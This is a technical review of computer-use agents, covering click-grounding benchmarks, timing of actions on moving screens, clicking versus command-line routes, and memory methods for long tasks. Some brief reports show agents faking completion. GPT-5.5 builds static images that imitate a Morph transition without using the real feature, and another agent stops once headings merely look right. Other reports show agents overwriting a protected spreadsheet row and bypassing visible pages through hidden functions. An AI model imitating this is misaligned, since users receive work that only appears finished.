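Reinforcement learning also seems to need few examples. *GUI-C²* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to locate targets roughly and then precisely. The model reached 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro with 4,624 training samples. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trained a model on 18,500 samples to crop the screen repeatedly, and that model reached 52.8%.

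### The best scores in 2026

*GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro for GPT-6 Astra. This figure does not come from OpenAI. The paper's own model has only four billion parameters and scored 75.96%. It predicts the parts of its answer in parallel, while the version that writes its answer from left to right scored 65.34%.

Several other approaches reached lower scores with small or medium-sized models. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) uses the model's own understanding of the screen to decide where to zoom. *BiGrounder* (2026) trains a model both to find an element from an instruction and to write an instruction for an element. *Seg2Click* (2026) predicts which pixels are clickable instead of predicting coordinates.

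| System | Method | ScreenSpot-Pro | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose model | 93.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| GroundAnything (4B) | Parallel prediction | 76.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL | Zooming guided by the model | 68.7% | *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | Several regions, then yes-or-no checks | 66.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| BiGrounder-4B | Training in both directions | 66.6% | *BiGrounder* |
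| Seg2Click-9B | Map of clickable pixels | 55.2% | *Seg2Click* |

Agents have become much better at finding icons. OS-Atlas-7B found 28.1% of the text targets at launch but only 4.0% of the icons. Li and colleagues point out that professional programs assume users know their symbols, which seldom appear in the web data that models train on. Many of Qwen3-VL's failures probably also came from icons that were too small to make out, because guided zooming raised its accuracy on icons from 14.1% to 40.6% in CAD programs and from 35.8% to 67.9% in office software, with no change to its training.

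A model's accuracy also depends on where the target is on the screen. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) tested models at points on a 40×40 grid and called the worst fifth of positions blind zones. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B was less accurate inside its blind zones for every type of element, platform and group of applications. A model can therefore be unreliable in parts of the screen even when its average score is high.

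### Misses that would have worked

The box rule also rejects some clicks that do what the user wants. Clicking the label of a checkbox usually ticks it, and a shop's product photo and product title often lead to the same page. Yuan and colleagues call a click correct if it has the same outcome as clicking the marked target. They built a program that carries out each click in a browser, records what happens and blocks any lasting change.

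The test covered three grounding models on two web applications. About one in five of the clicks rejected by the box rule had the right outcome on Gitea, a code-hosting site, and about one in three did on an online shop. Counting these clicks as correct raised accuracy by only about two points, because the models seldom missed the box.

On ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of the original benchmark, Yuan and colleagues estimate that the box rule lowers models' scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points. That can be enough to change a ranking, because the median gap between a new model and the strongest earlier model of its size was 1.15 points across 29 recent papers. Retraining the same model with a different random seed changed its score by up to 2.6 points. Many claimed improvements on the benchmark are therefore too small to trust. Using the more generous rule as a training reward did not produce a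 stable gain.

### Pixels or structure?

When the accessibility tree or the page's code lists the Save button, an agent can refer to it directly instead of finding it in a picture, which avoids the resolution problem. Methods for trimming these lists have made them more practical. Bai and colleagues describe Prune4Web, which cuts the number of candidate elements on a page from more than 500 to fewer than 20.

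The usual objection is that the list may be missing or wrong. Cheng and colleagues note that iOS and desktop applications often make this information hard to get, and that each platform uses its own format. Gou and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of a million popular websites, in which 95.9% of home pages had accessibility errors, with an average of 56.8 per page. Those errors may not affect the button that the agent needs, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's finding that most input controls on Android lacked a description is more relevant.

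Whether screenshots or text take less compute depends on the method. Bai and colleagues mention a screenshot-based agent, Aguvis, that used 1,196 input tokens per step, while text-based agents used about 4,000 to 6,000. They also describe a method that trims the accessibility tree to at most 2,000 tokens. Screenshots take more compute when an agent needs many model calls to find one button.

Direct comparisons from 2024 show no clear winner. On MiniWob, a set of simple web tasks, SeeClick scored 73.6% from images alone after training on 2,800 recorded attempts. A system that also received the page code scored 65.5% with the same number of recordings and 86.1% with 347,000. In Gou and colleagues' tests on live websites, GPT-4 finished 23.1% of tasks with UGround and 21.1% when choosing from a list. GPT-4o finished 19.2% with UGround and 22.1% when choosing from a list.

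A third option is to create the list from the screenshot. OmniParser detects elements in the image and describes them, so the planner can choose from a list even when the software supplies none. This requires two extra models, and an element they fail to detect will be missing from the list.

These results fit the mixed approach that many systems already take, although an agent can't always tell in advance when the structure has a gap.

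### Is grounding still the main obstacle?

Finding the right place to click was a serious problem for agents in 2024. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, GPT-4o completed 32.8% of the tasks with the first version of the grounding model UGround and 44.0% with a later version. GPT-4o was the planner in both cases, so the gain came from better grounding.

Gou and colleagues sampled 60 failures from each part of three benchmarks and found more planning errors than grounding errors on all three. In a grounding error, the planner describes the right element but the coordinates are wrong. In a planning error, the description itself is wrong, most often because the planner has accurately described the wrong element. Grounding errors were still frequent on phone and desktop screens, where icons can have obscure meanings, such as two cartoon people for a contacts list.

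More recent evidence supports the same conclusion for strong models. In Dong and colleagues' audit of failed attempts, clicking the wrong place or control caused only nine of 122 genuine failures. Yuan and colleagues' experiment shows how much accuracy depends on understanding the screen. They rewrote instructions such as "click the link 1.25.0" as tasks a user might give, such as "go to the admin configuration page". The screens and targets stayed the same, but accuracy under the box rule fell by 10 to 16 points. About a tenth of the rewritten instructions were clearly unsuitable, which explains part of the drop but probably not all.

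Misplaced clicks are still a problem for smaller models and in dense software. GroundAnything, one of the best small models, misses 28% of the icons in CAD programs. One set-up in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* scored 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 44.7% on UI-Vision, another desktop benchmark. Small error rates also add up over a task. If each click independently has a 93% chance of hitting its target, an agent will make 20 clicks without a miss only 23% of the time. Agents do better in practice because most buttons are easier to hit than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and because an agent can notice a miss and try again. Agents can also miss when a target moves after the screenshot, but that is a separate problem of speed.

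Grounding benchmarks also leave out hidden operations, which are commands that aren't visible until the agent opens a menu or uses a shortcut. In Excel, for instance, the command to freeze panes is on the View tab. An agent looking at the Home tab can't see the command, so it has to know or work out that it should open View first. ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test this, because each of its instructions has a target on the screen.

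## By what route, and how fast, should an agent act?

An agent that works from screenshots always acts on a slightly old picture, because the model needs several seconds to choose an action. If the screen changes during that time, the action is out of date.

In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent has to select the Deluxe Suite at a Paris hotel on an imitation travel site. A discount pop-up drifts around the results page, and the agent must close it before clicking on the hotel. In one attempt, the agent located the Close button when the pop-up was in the upper right and clicked there, but missed. By the next screenshot the pop-up had moved to the lower left, and after another miss it was in the middle right.

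Suppose the agent aims at the centre of a target $w$ pixels wide that moves sideways at $v$ pixels per second. If $\Delta t$ is the time between screenshot and click, the click lands only if

$$v\,\Delta t < \frac{w}{2}$$

If a 24-pixel Close button drifts at 20 pixels per second, an agent aiming at the centre of where it last saw the button has 0.6 seconds to click before it misses. After a five-second delay, the button has moved 100 pixels, and more reasoning only lengthens the delay $\Delta t$.

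A different harness can help, however. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had the open model Qwen3.8-27B click on a moving balloon. The model always succeeded when the interface paused until it responded, and always failed when the balloon kept moving at four pixels per second or more. They then had the harness monitor the screen while the model computed, and update the pending click to the balloon's latest position. Success rose from 0% to 100%, though the model took just as long to respond.

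Rerunning the model on a newer screenshot did worse. At two pixels per second, the original click always hit, but a second model call added so much delay that the new click always missed. Rerunning the model worked well only when the screen changed once and then stayed still.

The update took about a thousandth of a second because it was a small program written for that task. It can't help when the right action changes, as in another of Chen and Wang's tests, where a trading signal reverses. It also can't make up for a slow response, such as when the same model took 5.3 seconds to click a notification that disappeared after four. They tested their own controller on five artificial tasks, so the 100% shows that stale clicks are avoidable in principle, but not that a general agent can avoid them.

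### Where the time goes

In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed Agent S2, a leading open-source agent of the time, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Planning the next action and reflecting on the last one took 75 to 94% of the time, depending on the application. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions together took less than 6%. An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues say takes an ordinary user less than 30 seconds.

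Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the harness sent the model the whole history again at every step. An agent that needed half as many steps would therefore finish in well under half the time. For example, if the time per step rises evenly from $t$ to $3t$ over 50 steps, the full run takes $100t$ and the first 25 steps take about $37.5t$.

Researchers worked out a human route through every OSWorld task and compared the routes of 16 agents with these. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best agent completed 42.5% of the tasks but scored only 17.4% on the strictest efficiency measure.

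Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot often slowed the agent further. The harness took 3 to 26 seconds to generate the tree, which can have thousands of entries in LibreOffice. On one word-processing task, the agent took 21 steps with screenshots alone and 50, the maximum, with the tree. On a task in the image editor GIMP, the tree cut the steps from 49 to 17. These are single tasks, so they are weak evidence of which programs benefit.

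### Faster models, and slower ones

Agents have since become much faster, and on short tasks the fastest now work at roughly human speed. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting on 50 representative OSWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra, on its low reasoning setting, averaged about 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8%, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 86 seconds and scored 87.6%.

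On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Astra's high setting took about 15 minutes per task, compared with OpenAI's simulated 40 minutes, and reached a partial score of 75.0%. People take much longer on these tasks but complete them.

Agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in speed. At its maximum reasoning setting, the open model Kimi K3 matched Astra's score on the short tasks but took 4.4 times as long as Astra did at its high reasoning setting.

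Reducing a model's reasoning can make an agent slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task on its low setting and 268 on medium, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. On medium it wrote more than twice as many tokens but needed 32.5 steps instead of 56. On low it repeated actions that had failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. The best setting also depends on how long the task is. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium effort doubled the time on short tasks without improving the score, but raised the score on long tasks from 35.3% to 59.9%.

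A faster connection to the screen can also slow an agent down. A typical harness takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, yet Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The old delay had given programs time to respond. Screenshots now arrived before the software had reacted, and the model hadn't learned to wait. After opening the Save As dialog, for instance, the agent received a screenshot without it and requested a new one 5.8 seconds later.

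### Several actions for each look

Batching, or putting several actions into one step, saves time. On OSWorld 2.0, batching reduced Claude Opus 4.8's average from 190.5 steps per task to about 103. The share of tasks it completed rose from 18.5% to 20.6%, and its partial score rose from 49.3% to 54.8%.

The agent's individual tool calls, such as clicks and keystrokes, rose from 190.5 to 481.8 per task, or nearly five per step. It completed only about two more tasks out of 108, which could be chance. Opus 4.7's completion rate rose more, from 13.9% to 18.2%, although its partial score stayed at about 49%. Batching seems to roughly halve how often the agent looks at the screen without hurting results on this benchmark.

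The effect on speed is clearer. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted Astra to one action per response, its score on the short tasks stayed at 91.6%, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

In return, the agent doesn't see the screens between actions. That is safe when each result is predictable, as when the agent types a web address and presses Enter. Filling in a form is riskier if choosing a country changes the fields below it. The harness won't catch every mistake, because a click on the wrong field still counts as a success. If each action had a 2% chance of producing an unexpected screen, a batch of five would go as planned only about 90% of the time. Batching is usually worth that risk on a disposable test machine, but the agent should check the screen before making a payment or deleting anything.

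### Clicking or code

An agent can often avoid the screen by typing commands on a command line, running scripts that change files directly, or calling an application programming interface (API), the set of functions that a program offers to other programs. One command can rename 500 files, with no pop-ups to interrupt the work.

An agent can even remove the timing problem by writing code. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to reach a passing score in Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over obstacles. It injected a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys, so the model's response time didn't delay the jumps.

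Three comparisons from May and June 2026 tested both routes on the same tasks. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested the coding agents Codex and Claude Code on OSWorld-Verified without giving them special tools for controlling the screen. In *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues built 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting states and checks for both kinds of agent. Their command-line agents used skills, which are ready-made commands for particular programs. *OpenComputer* (2026) used 343 tasks, across 14 applications, that suited both routes.

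| Comparison | Model | Clicking | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| *Towards Universal Digital Agents* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Best agent of each kind | 59.1% | 48.2% |
| *OpenComputer* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 67.2% |

Clicking agents scored higher each time, but command-line agents did surprisingly well on tasks designed for the screen. Some of the gap on OSWorld-Verified is due to scoring. An audit raised the two coding agents' scores to 71.8% and 68.5%. The clicking agents' scores were not audited in this way, but an audit would probably raise them too, since Dong and colleagues found that clicking agents on OSWorld had sometimes been wrongly marked as failing.

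Much of the remaining gap seems to come from missing commands. When Zhou and colleagues added skills, the command-line result rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, above the best clicking agent's score. The benchmark's own checks guided those additions, so 69.3% is what an agent could achieve with well-fitted tools, and it would probably score lower in an unfamiliar program.

The command line was also much faster. In *OpenComputer*, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds per task with commands and 622 by clicking. At those rates it would complete about 17 tasks an hour with commands and about four by clicking. For work where failures are harmless and easy to spot, that difference in speed matters more than a six-point gap. Part of the delay is due to the model, though, because GPT-5.4 took only 288 seconds per task by clicking and passed 75.2%.

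*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that on phones, all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents, with the largest advantages in filtering and ranking many items. This evidence is limited because the 45 tasks came from a set called the "CLI-Advantage Suite", and because the screen agents ran on fairly small open models while the best command-line agent used Claude Opus 4.7.

### When code misses the real object

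Models take different routes. XLANG Lab estimated that, on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and about 37% on clicking. In a separate count of the main approach in each task, GPT-5.5 relied on code in 71% of tasks, while Opus 4.7 relied on code in 14%, clicking in 27% and a combination of the two in 47%. The two models still completed almost the same number of tasks in these runs, 14 and 15.

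They failed in different ways. One task asked for a slide transition called Morph, in which objects on one slide move and change shape to become the objects on the next. GPT-5.5 watched the tutorial and identified the right effects, but it generated a series of finished images and put those in the presentation. The result might look similar, but the file had no editable objects for the transition to act on. This mistake is easy to make with code because a script can imitate a result without using the feature that normally produces it.

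Clicking did not guarantee success either, since Opus 4.7 worked through the menus on the same task and also produced only approximate pictures. In the purchasing task with changing rules, GPT-5.5 used code to edit the spreadsheet's underlying file and made a structural error, overwriting a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but lost track of information over a long series of screens and missed a manager's approval that arrived late.

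### Mixing the two

If each route has its own weaknesses, an agent should be able to choose between them. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tests this choice by adding tools to the OSWorld tasks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for making a program's functions available to a model. The benchmark measures whether an agent can operate the screen, call tools, and pick the better route and the right tool. An ordinary OSWorld score can't separate these abilities.

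*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles, each played by a model. A manager picks the next subtask and sends it to either a clicking executor or a command-line executor. An auditor with read-only access checks the result before the manager continues.

On OSWorld 2.0, this raised the completion rate of Qwen 3.7-Plus from 2.8% to 8.3%. On a 34-task subset, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.6% to 35.3%, or from 7 tasks to 12. (The paper's abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%.) Qwen's output grew from 28,900 to 104,000 tokens per task.

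The harness also keeps a record of progress and audits every subtask, so mixing tools may not have caused these gains. The same harness raised Qwen from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where all the work happens on the command line. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from the record and the audits.

One of Ma and colleagues' examples bears on the choice of route. Agents had to correct the heading styles in a document using LibreOffice. One agent edited the file's code directly, stopped once the headings looked right, and scored 0.00. The three-part harness used the program's own controls, confirmed that all 15 headings had the required style, and scored 0.89. The zero is partly due to the rule that the agent had to use LibreOffice, so a user who cared only about the finished document might judge the first attempt less harshly.

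### Is clicking a stopgap?

*CLI-Anything* (2026) argues that software should give agents a separate interface, with commands for creating things, structured text for inspecting them and previews from the real program. People would still use the screen, and agents could fall back on it. The argument draws on programming, where agents do well partly because they can run their work and see whether tests fail. Most applications already contain the functions this interface needs, so developers would mainly have to expose them.

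Hu and colleagues think visual control will stay necessary. They cite a 2018 estimate that 60 to 80% of business workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces. They also argue that visual signals, such as a red warning, can help an agent recover from errors. *ClawGUI* (2026) adds that users can't watch or interrupt an agent when it acts through commands. Its own agent uses commands where an application supports them and the screen everywhere else.

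The 2018 estimate is weak evidence about the future because it predates agents that could help write the missing interfaces. Zhou and colleagues' result supports *CLI-Anything* on this point, since adding commands closed the gap without a better model. The problem of oversight also looks solvable. A program can show a preview or ask for confirmation before it runs a command, although most users find a list of commands harder to understand than a moving pointer.

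Somebody has to build and maintain an interface that agents can call for every program, and an agent's user rarely controls another company's website or the old system at work. Website owners can also block unwanted automated access, and an agent that bypasses the visible page by calling hidden functions creates a separate safety problem. The view that screen use is a stopgap is most convincing for documents, data and bulk operations in software with good commands. For unfamiliar websites, old business systems and work that someone must judge by eye, agents will probably need the screen for years, and they will need a way to cope with screenshots that are already out of date when they act.

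## How does an agent keep track of a long task?

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so at every step the harness has to send whatever the model needs to know about earlier steps. An agent's session memory is what it keeps about its current task. The simplest policy is to keep everything, but this uses many tokens on long tasks. Every alternative leaves out something the agent may need later.

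### What it costs to keep everything

Suppose each screenshot takes $s$ = 1,500 tokens, and ignore all text. If the harness keeps every screenshot, the prompt at step $n$ contains $n$ of them, so the total over $N$ steps is

$$s(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{sN(N+1)}{2}$$

In a 300-step task, the last prompt has 450,000 tokens, and the model processes about 68 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. If the harness keeps only the latest three screenshots, no prompt exceeds 4,500 tokens and the total falls to about 1.35 million, a fiftieth as many.

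Prompt caching reduces the computation needed for long histories. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. A server can store these results and reuse them if the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. An agent that only adds to its history therefore needs new computation for just one screenshot per step.

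Deleting an old screenshot invalidates the cache for every token after it, because those tokens now follow different text and the server has to process them again. The table compares four policies over 300 steps, assuming a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. All figures are in millions of tokens.

| Screenshots kept | Processed anew | Read from cache | Cost, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
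| All | 0.5 | 67.3 | 7.2 |
| Latest 100, deleting one per step | 30.2 | 7.4 | 30.9 |
| Up to 100, deleting 50 at a time | 0.8 | 29.5 | 3.7 |
| Latest 3 | 1.3 | almost none | 1.3 |

Keeping only the latest 100 screenshots costs about four times as much as keeping them all, because from step 101 onwards the harness drops the oldest screenshot at every step, which changes the start of the prompt and breaks the cache. Deleting 50 at once breaks the cache only four times in the whole task. Keeping only the latest three is cheapest, even though it gets almost no benefit from the cache, but the agent then has no screenshots of anything earlier.

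Some developers offer these methods ready-made. Anthropic's context editing, for example, clears old tool results, including screenshots, once a prompt passes a set size. Its memory tool lets the model save notes in files outside the prompt and read them later.

### What forgetting does to an expense claim

One recorded attempt at OSWorld 2.0's expense-claim task took 493 steps across five applications. The user had attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wanted the registration, flights and hotels reimbursed. The agent read the account codes at step 9. It opened the receipt for a stay in Menlo Park at step 102 and looked up the user's employee number and cost centre in an earlier claim at step 139. At step 290 it was filling in the first page of the new form, 281 steps after reading the codes.

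An approximate memory is not enough for this work. The Menlo Park receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, for a total of $2,353.99. If an agent remembers only "four nights at $461.50", its memory is accurate but incomplete, and it will claim $1,846.00, which is $507.99 too little.

*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 retained much of the evidence throughout the task, but exact details of the daily allowances and attachments had become inaccurate by the time it submitted the claim. The paper's explanation is that agents often store the state of a task only in their own compressed reasoning, so early information can disappear before they produce the final document. This explanation comes from reading trajectories and fits the errors, but an agent could also enter a wrong amount because it misread a receipt or didn't check the form.

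### Windows, summaries and smaller pictures

A sliding window keeps the most recent screenshots and drops the rest. ByteDance's UI-TARS keeps the last five, along with the text of earlier steps. Tian and colleagues tested it on 19 phone tasks that take more than 30 steps on average. Some repeat one operation, such as adding an expense, 10 or 20 times. Others combine different jobs, so a detail from one app matters in another.

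UI-TARS, which keeps a window of earlier screens, completed 36.8% of the tasks. The better version of M3A, an agent that writes a short text summary after each step, completed 28.9%. UI-TARS did better on the combined tasks, probably because it could still see the original screens. M3A did better on the repetitive ones, where old screens from nearly identical subtasks may have distracted UI-TARS. The two agents use different underlying models, so the overall gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

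When an agent summarizes its history, it has to decide what matters before it knows what it will need. Bai and colleagues' PAL-UI keeps summaries but can also look back at earlier screens. Another approach stores only the changes between consecutive observations, which saves many tokens when a single web page takes 40,000 to 500,000. HiconAgent compresses its history and needs about 29% less computation than the same model with the full history.

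Harnesses can also keep every screenshot but make the old ones smaller. SimpAgent compresses each past image into 64 tokens, which reduces the computation in its language model by 27%. In the 300-step example, this compression would shrink the last prompt from 450,000 tokens to about 21,000, and the total across all steps from 68 million to 3.3 million. Sixty-four tokens are probably enough to convey which page was open, but they are unlikely to preserve the amounts on a receipt.

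Other methods leave the prompt unchanged and discard most of the intermediate results that the server stores for it. These results take up memory on the graphics processor, where five screenshots can require more than 80 gigabytes. ST-Lite, one of these methods, keeps 10 to 20% of the results and generates output 2.45 times as fast. The whole run is only 1.4 times as fast, because reading each new prompt takes as long as before.

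### Writing the task as a program

An ordinary computer program can run for a very long time with little memory because its structure determines what to keep. It holds on to its variables and discards the working details of each loop once that loop is done. Tian and colleagues' AgentProg applies the same idea to phone agents. Before it acts, the model writes a plan in everyday language, with variables in braces. For a request to complete everything on today's to-do list, the plan could be:

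1. Open the note that contains the list.
2. Record the items as {task_list}.
3. For each {task_item} in {task_list}, do what it says.

The harness keeps {task_list} in the prompt throughout. When the agent finishes an item, the harness removes that item's screens and actions from the prompt. When the loop returns to a line of the plan, the harness adds a record of what happened there last time. The changing part of the prompt stayed at about 9,000 tokens over 50 steps. The rest is about 12,500 tokens of fixed instructions, which a server can cache.

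AgentProg also keeps a list of assumptions about the phone's current state and checks it against each new screen. If it has recorded that a new contact's name and email are filled in, but the phone shows the home screen, it marks the form as lost, reopens the app and fills in the form again. An agent without this list might try to click a Save button that is no longer there.

AgentProg completed 68.4% of the 19 long tasks, or 13 of them. M3A used the same planning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the planner doesn't explain its much lower score, although AgentProg also had a specialised model to locate buttons. Removing one part of AgentProg at a time lowered its score to:

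- 35.1% without the list of beliefs
- 39.5% without the removal of finished branches and loops
- 50.0% without declared variables

Without its beliefs, AgentProg did no better than UI-TARS with five screenshots, so most of its advantage depends on combining a compact history with regular checks against the screen.

AgentProg was much slower than UI-TARS, averaging 44 minutes instead of about five on tasks that both agents completed. It also wrote about 180,000 tokens per task, compared with 3,200. Tian and colleagues argue that users care more about accuracy than speed when long tasks run in the background. That is reasonable when the agent is adding a batch of calendar entries, but less so when someone is waiting to use the phone.

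### Letting a second model choose what to remember

AgentProg uses a plan to decide what stays in the prompt. *MementoGUI* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate controller to make that choice. For each new screenshot, the controller scores how much the screen is likely to matter later, writes a short summary, and draws a box around the relevant part. If the score is above a threshold, the harness saves the summary and a crop of the boxed area. When this store fills up, the controller merges older entries and keeps a few of their crops. The agent's own model needs no retraining because it receives the memory as ordinary text and images. MementoGUI can also retrieve past tasks, but the figures below leave that out.

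The table shows how often three small models chose the recorded action on GUI-Odyssey, a collection of phone tasks that span several apps.

| Memory | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | MAI-UI-8B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| Full history | 66.3% | 44.8% | 38.9% |
| Text summaries | 62.2% | 38.3% | 45.5% |
| MementoGUI | 67.7% | 49.1% | 48.3% |

Removing the crops lowered UI-Venus's score from 67.7% to 64.2%, so they account for part of the gain. Although UI-Venus matched more individual actions with MementoGUI, it still got every step right in only 2.7% of tasks, up from 1.3% without any history. The benchmark compares each action with a recording, so it can penalise an agent for taking a different route that would have worked.

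Stronger models gained little when MementoGUI replaced their ordinary conversation history. GPT-5.5's score rose from 54.5% to 55.7% with 26% more tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 60.6% to 61.9% with 68% more tokens.

### Recording what is done

Many agents keep notes of names, amounts and other details as they work. Notes preserve facts with little overhead, but an agent can't tell from a list of facts how much of the task it has finished. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, asked an agent to delete three particular expenses from a long list of similar ones. It noted the three names and deleted some entries, but did not record which. It then went back over parts of the list it had already dealt with until it reached the 100-step limit.

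The same agent finished the task in 31 steps when it also recorded the status of each expense. This single example was chosen to illustrate the method, but it isolates the problem well because the agent had the right names both times.

Liu and colleagues call their method Active Task-Driving Memory (ATMem). It gives the agent an explicit execution state, a record of which items are done, pending or excluded. The record has these parts:

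- **Phase:** "harvest" while the agent is collecting information, and "execute" once it starts to act on it.
- **Files:** the sources it still has to read and those it has finished.
- **Constraints:** conditions from the user's instruction, such as a date range.
- **Fields:** the details each item needs, such as name, amount and category. The agent locks this list once it has settled on it, so the format stays the same for the rest of the task.
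- **Items:** each with its own number, its content, and a status of remaining, finished or skipped.

At every step, the model receives the current record, the screenshot and the history. It replies with its reasoning, its next action and an updated record.

Suppose a user asks the agent to enter March travel expenses from five receipts. The agent reads all five, then starts filling in the expense form. After it saves two, a pop-up interrupts it and the form reopens blank.

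| Receipt | After reading | At the interruption | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train, 3 March, $42 | remaining | finished | finished |
| 2. Taxi, 3 March, $18 | remaining | finished | finished |
| 3. Hotel, 4 March, $160 | remaining | remaining | finished |
| 4. Taxi, 5 March, $18 | remaining | remaining | finished |
| 5. Train, 2 April, $42 | skipped | skipped | skipped |

With the record, the agent can see that the hotel is next. With only a list of amounts, it would have to work out from the history which of the two $18 taxi rides it had entered, if any. Entering the first ride again would bring the claim to $256 instead of the correct $238, and leaving out the second as a duplicate would bring it to $220. The agent might also include the April train by mistake, because its amount matches an expense the agent is supposed to claim.

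The record is only as accurate as the agent's updates. If the agent marks the hotel as finished when it clicks Save, but the app rejects the entry, it will later skip the hotel. ATMem therefore instructs the agent to change an item's status only after the operation has succeeded, though the same model that acts also judges success. In Ma and colleagues' LongHorizon-Harness, a separate auditor makes that check.

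### Learning when to keep a record

Keeping a record takes extra tokens, and many tasks don't need one. Liu and colleagues trained their model in two stages to teach it how and when to use ATMem.

They first had an agent with a GPT-5 planner attempt about 1,100 phone tasks, using ATMem where it seemed useful. They kept only the attempts that passed an automatic check, which gave the smaller model 21,713 steps to imitate.

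The second stage is a variant of GRPO. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, eight with its memory on and eight with it off. Attempts without memory still include the earlier screens, actions and reasoning. Each attempt $i$ earns the reward

$$R_i = V_i - \alpha z_i \rho_i$$

where $V_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $z_i$ is 1 if memory is on and 0 if it is off, $\rho_i$ is the share of steps in which the model keeps a record, and $\alpha$ sets the price of doing so.

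Suppose a smaller group has two attempts with memory and two without, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the model keeps a record at every step when it can. If only the attempts with memory succeed, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0. GRPO compares these with the group's average and gives the attempts with memory an advantage of +1 each and the others −1, so training encourages the model to keep a record. If all four succeed, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1. The attempts with memory then get −1 each and the others +1, so training discourages keeping a record that made no difference.

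On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the results for the eight-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Tasks completed | Tasks in which it used ATMem |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 47.6% | – |
| Imitation | 70.7% | 48.2% |
| Imitation, then ordinary GRPO | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with memory on and off | 76.6% | 31.9% |

The final score was 3.3 points, or about four tasks, above that of UI-TARS-2, a model with 230 billion parameters. AgentProg scored slightly higher, at 78.0%, but used the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as its planner.

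The rise from 47.6% to 76.6% can't all be credited to memory. Most of it came from imitation, which also taught the model how to operate phone apps, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same attempts without the record. The final model used ATMem in fewer than a third of the tasks. Training that compared attempts with memory on and off raised the score by only 1.8 points over ordinary GRPO, or about two tasks, though it considerably reduced memory use.

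Long tasks remain hard even when an agent keeps a status for each item. Liu and colleagues built a harder test in which agents must act on every entry that fits an instruction and leave similar entries alone. It has 32 tasks at each of three difficulty levels. Their model completed two tasks at the easiest level, two at the middle level and one at the hardest. An agent with GPT-5.2 as its planner completed six, two and one, respectively.

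The failures of another small agent, MAI-UI-8B, suggest how much a status record could help on this test. In about 41% of them, the agent repeated the same work in a loop. In one case, it had to text several people and was still trying to add the second phone number at step 60. A list of completed items directly addresses that problem, but it would not necessarily prevent the 22% of failures that came from stopping too early or the 21% that came from running out of steps.

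### Would a longer context window be enough?

The 450,000 tokens in the 300-step example already fit into the largest context windows, and caching lowers the cost of sending them. A complete history also contains every action the agent took, so a sufficiently capable model could work out which receipts it had entered. On this view, summaries and status lists are temporary aids for models that can't yet read a long history reliably.

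Some of Zeng and colleagues' results support this. Two of the three models in their table did better with full history than with text summaries. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had their ordinary conversation history, improved by little more than a point when MementoGUI selected the memory for them.

But more history did not always help. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B chose the right action less often with its full history than with none. On a set of web tasks, its score fell from 17.8% to 13.6%, and the score of a 32-billion-parameter version fell from 19.0% to 16.5%. The extra information seems to have interfered with these models' choices more than it helped.

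ATMem's training provides more direct evidence on the problem of status. Through most of the training, attempts with memory on succeeded more often than attempts with memory off, even though the latter still had the history. The comparison is somewhat biased towards ATMem, since the model had already learned by imitation to rely on a record. Still, it suggests that an agent can have a value in its history without knowing whether the value has been used. Without a status list, the agent has to work that out again at every step, and one mistake can produce a duplicate or missing entry.

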